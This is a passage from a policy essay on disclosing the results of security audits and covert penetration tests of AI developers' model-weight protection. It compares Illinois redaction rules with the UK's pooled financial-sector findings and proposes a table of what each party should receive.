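The public has good reason to want the results, since a stolen or corrupted model could harm people who never used it. But an exact description of how testers reached the weights would help a thief, especially before the company has fixed the flaws they found.

Illinois tries to solve this with redactions. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove details if publishing them would endanger trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must, as far as possible, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state also receives a redacted copy, so officials may not see the most important security findings. That is a serious weakness if the purpose is to let someone outside the company check whether it has fixed the problems.

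Thirty days is also too short for a covert test, since banks get eight weeks just to write their repair plans. A developer that had to publish within a month would probably redact nearly everything of interest.

The UK regulators avoid the problem by publishing only pooled findings. Their 2025 review sorts weaknesses from 13 assessments into five areas, links each one to a widely used set of security guidelines, and suggests improvements for boards and technical staff at any financial firm to consider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds its own view of the threats. Readers learn that helpdesks often fail to check callers' identities, but not which firms have this weakness.

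The method would work less well for AI because there are so few developers. If six companies each took a test every three years, an authority would collect two results a year and need six and a half years to reach 13. By then the early findings would describe systems that no longer existed. If the authority published sooner, readers could guess which companies it meant. For example, if it reviewed three tests and reported that one developer never noticed the theft of its dummy weights, each of the two developers that did notice could narrow the failure down to two companies, and one talkative employee could reveal which it was.

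An authority could better protect companies' anonymity by also testing the cloud companies that store the weights, dropping findings that apply to only one company, or publishing its review every two or three years. Each of these steps makes the review later or vaguer.

Pooled findings also can't show whether a particular company is careless. To show that, the authority would have to publish some facts about each company and keep others secret.

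| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, including routes and logs | The developer, its board committee and the authority | As soon as it is complete |
| Urgent flaws in shared software | The supplier, then other affected companies | Immediately |
| Lessons without names or technical details | Other developers and cloud companies | After the main repairs |
| Dates, length, targets tested and testers' identity | The public, by company | After the test |
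| Whether the company finished its repairs on time | The public, by company | After the agreed deadline |
| Common weaknesses | The public, without company names | Every two or three years |

The public information about each company would resemble the attestation that banks receive, although bank attestations normally go to other authorities rather than the public. The information would show, for example, that a company had let outsiders test the protection of its weights but had never tested its escalation procedure, and customers and journalists could then ask why.

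Illinois could publish pooled lessons from audits and covert tests without changing its law. From 2029 the state must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about serious incidents. The report doesn't have to cover audits, but it must include other information the state considers relevant to the safety of advanced models. The lessons would fit that description if the state received enough detail to draw them.

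Banerjee and Aarne would instead classify the results of the government's tests and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. This would help developers improve their defences and reveal little to attackers, but the public would have to trust officials and companies that both prefer good results. Even in a classified programme, the government could publish which companies it tested and when.

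The authority should not publish which companies lost their flags, because that would bring back the pass mark that the ECB deliberately avoids.
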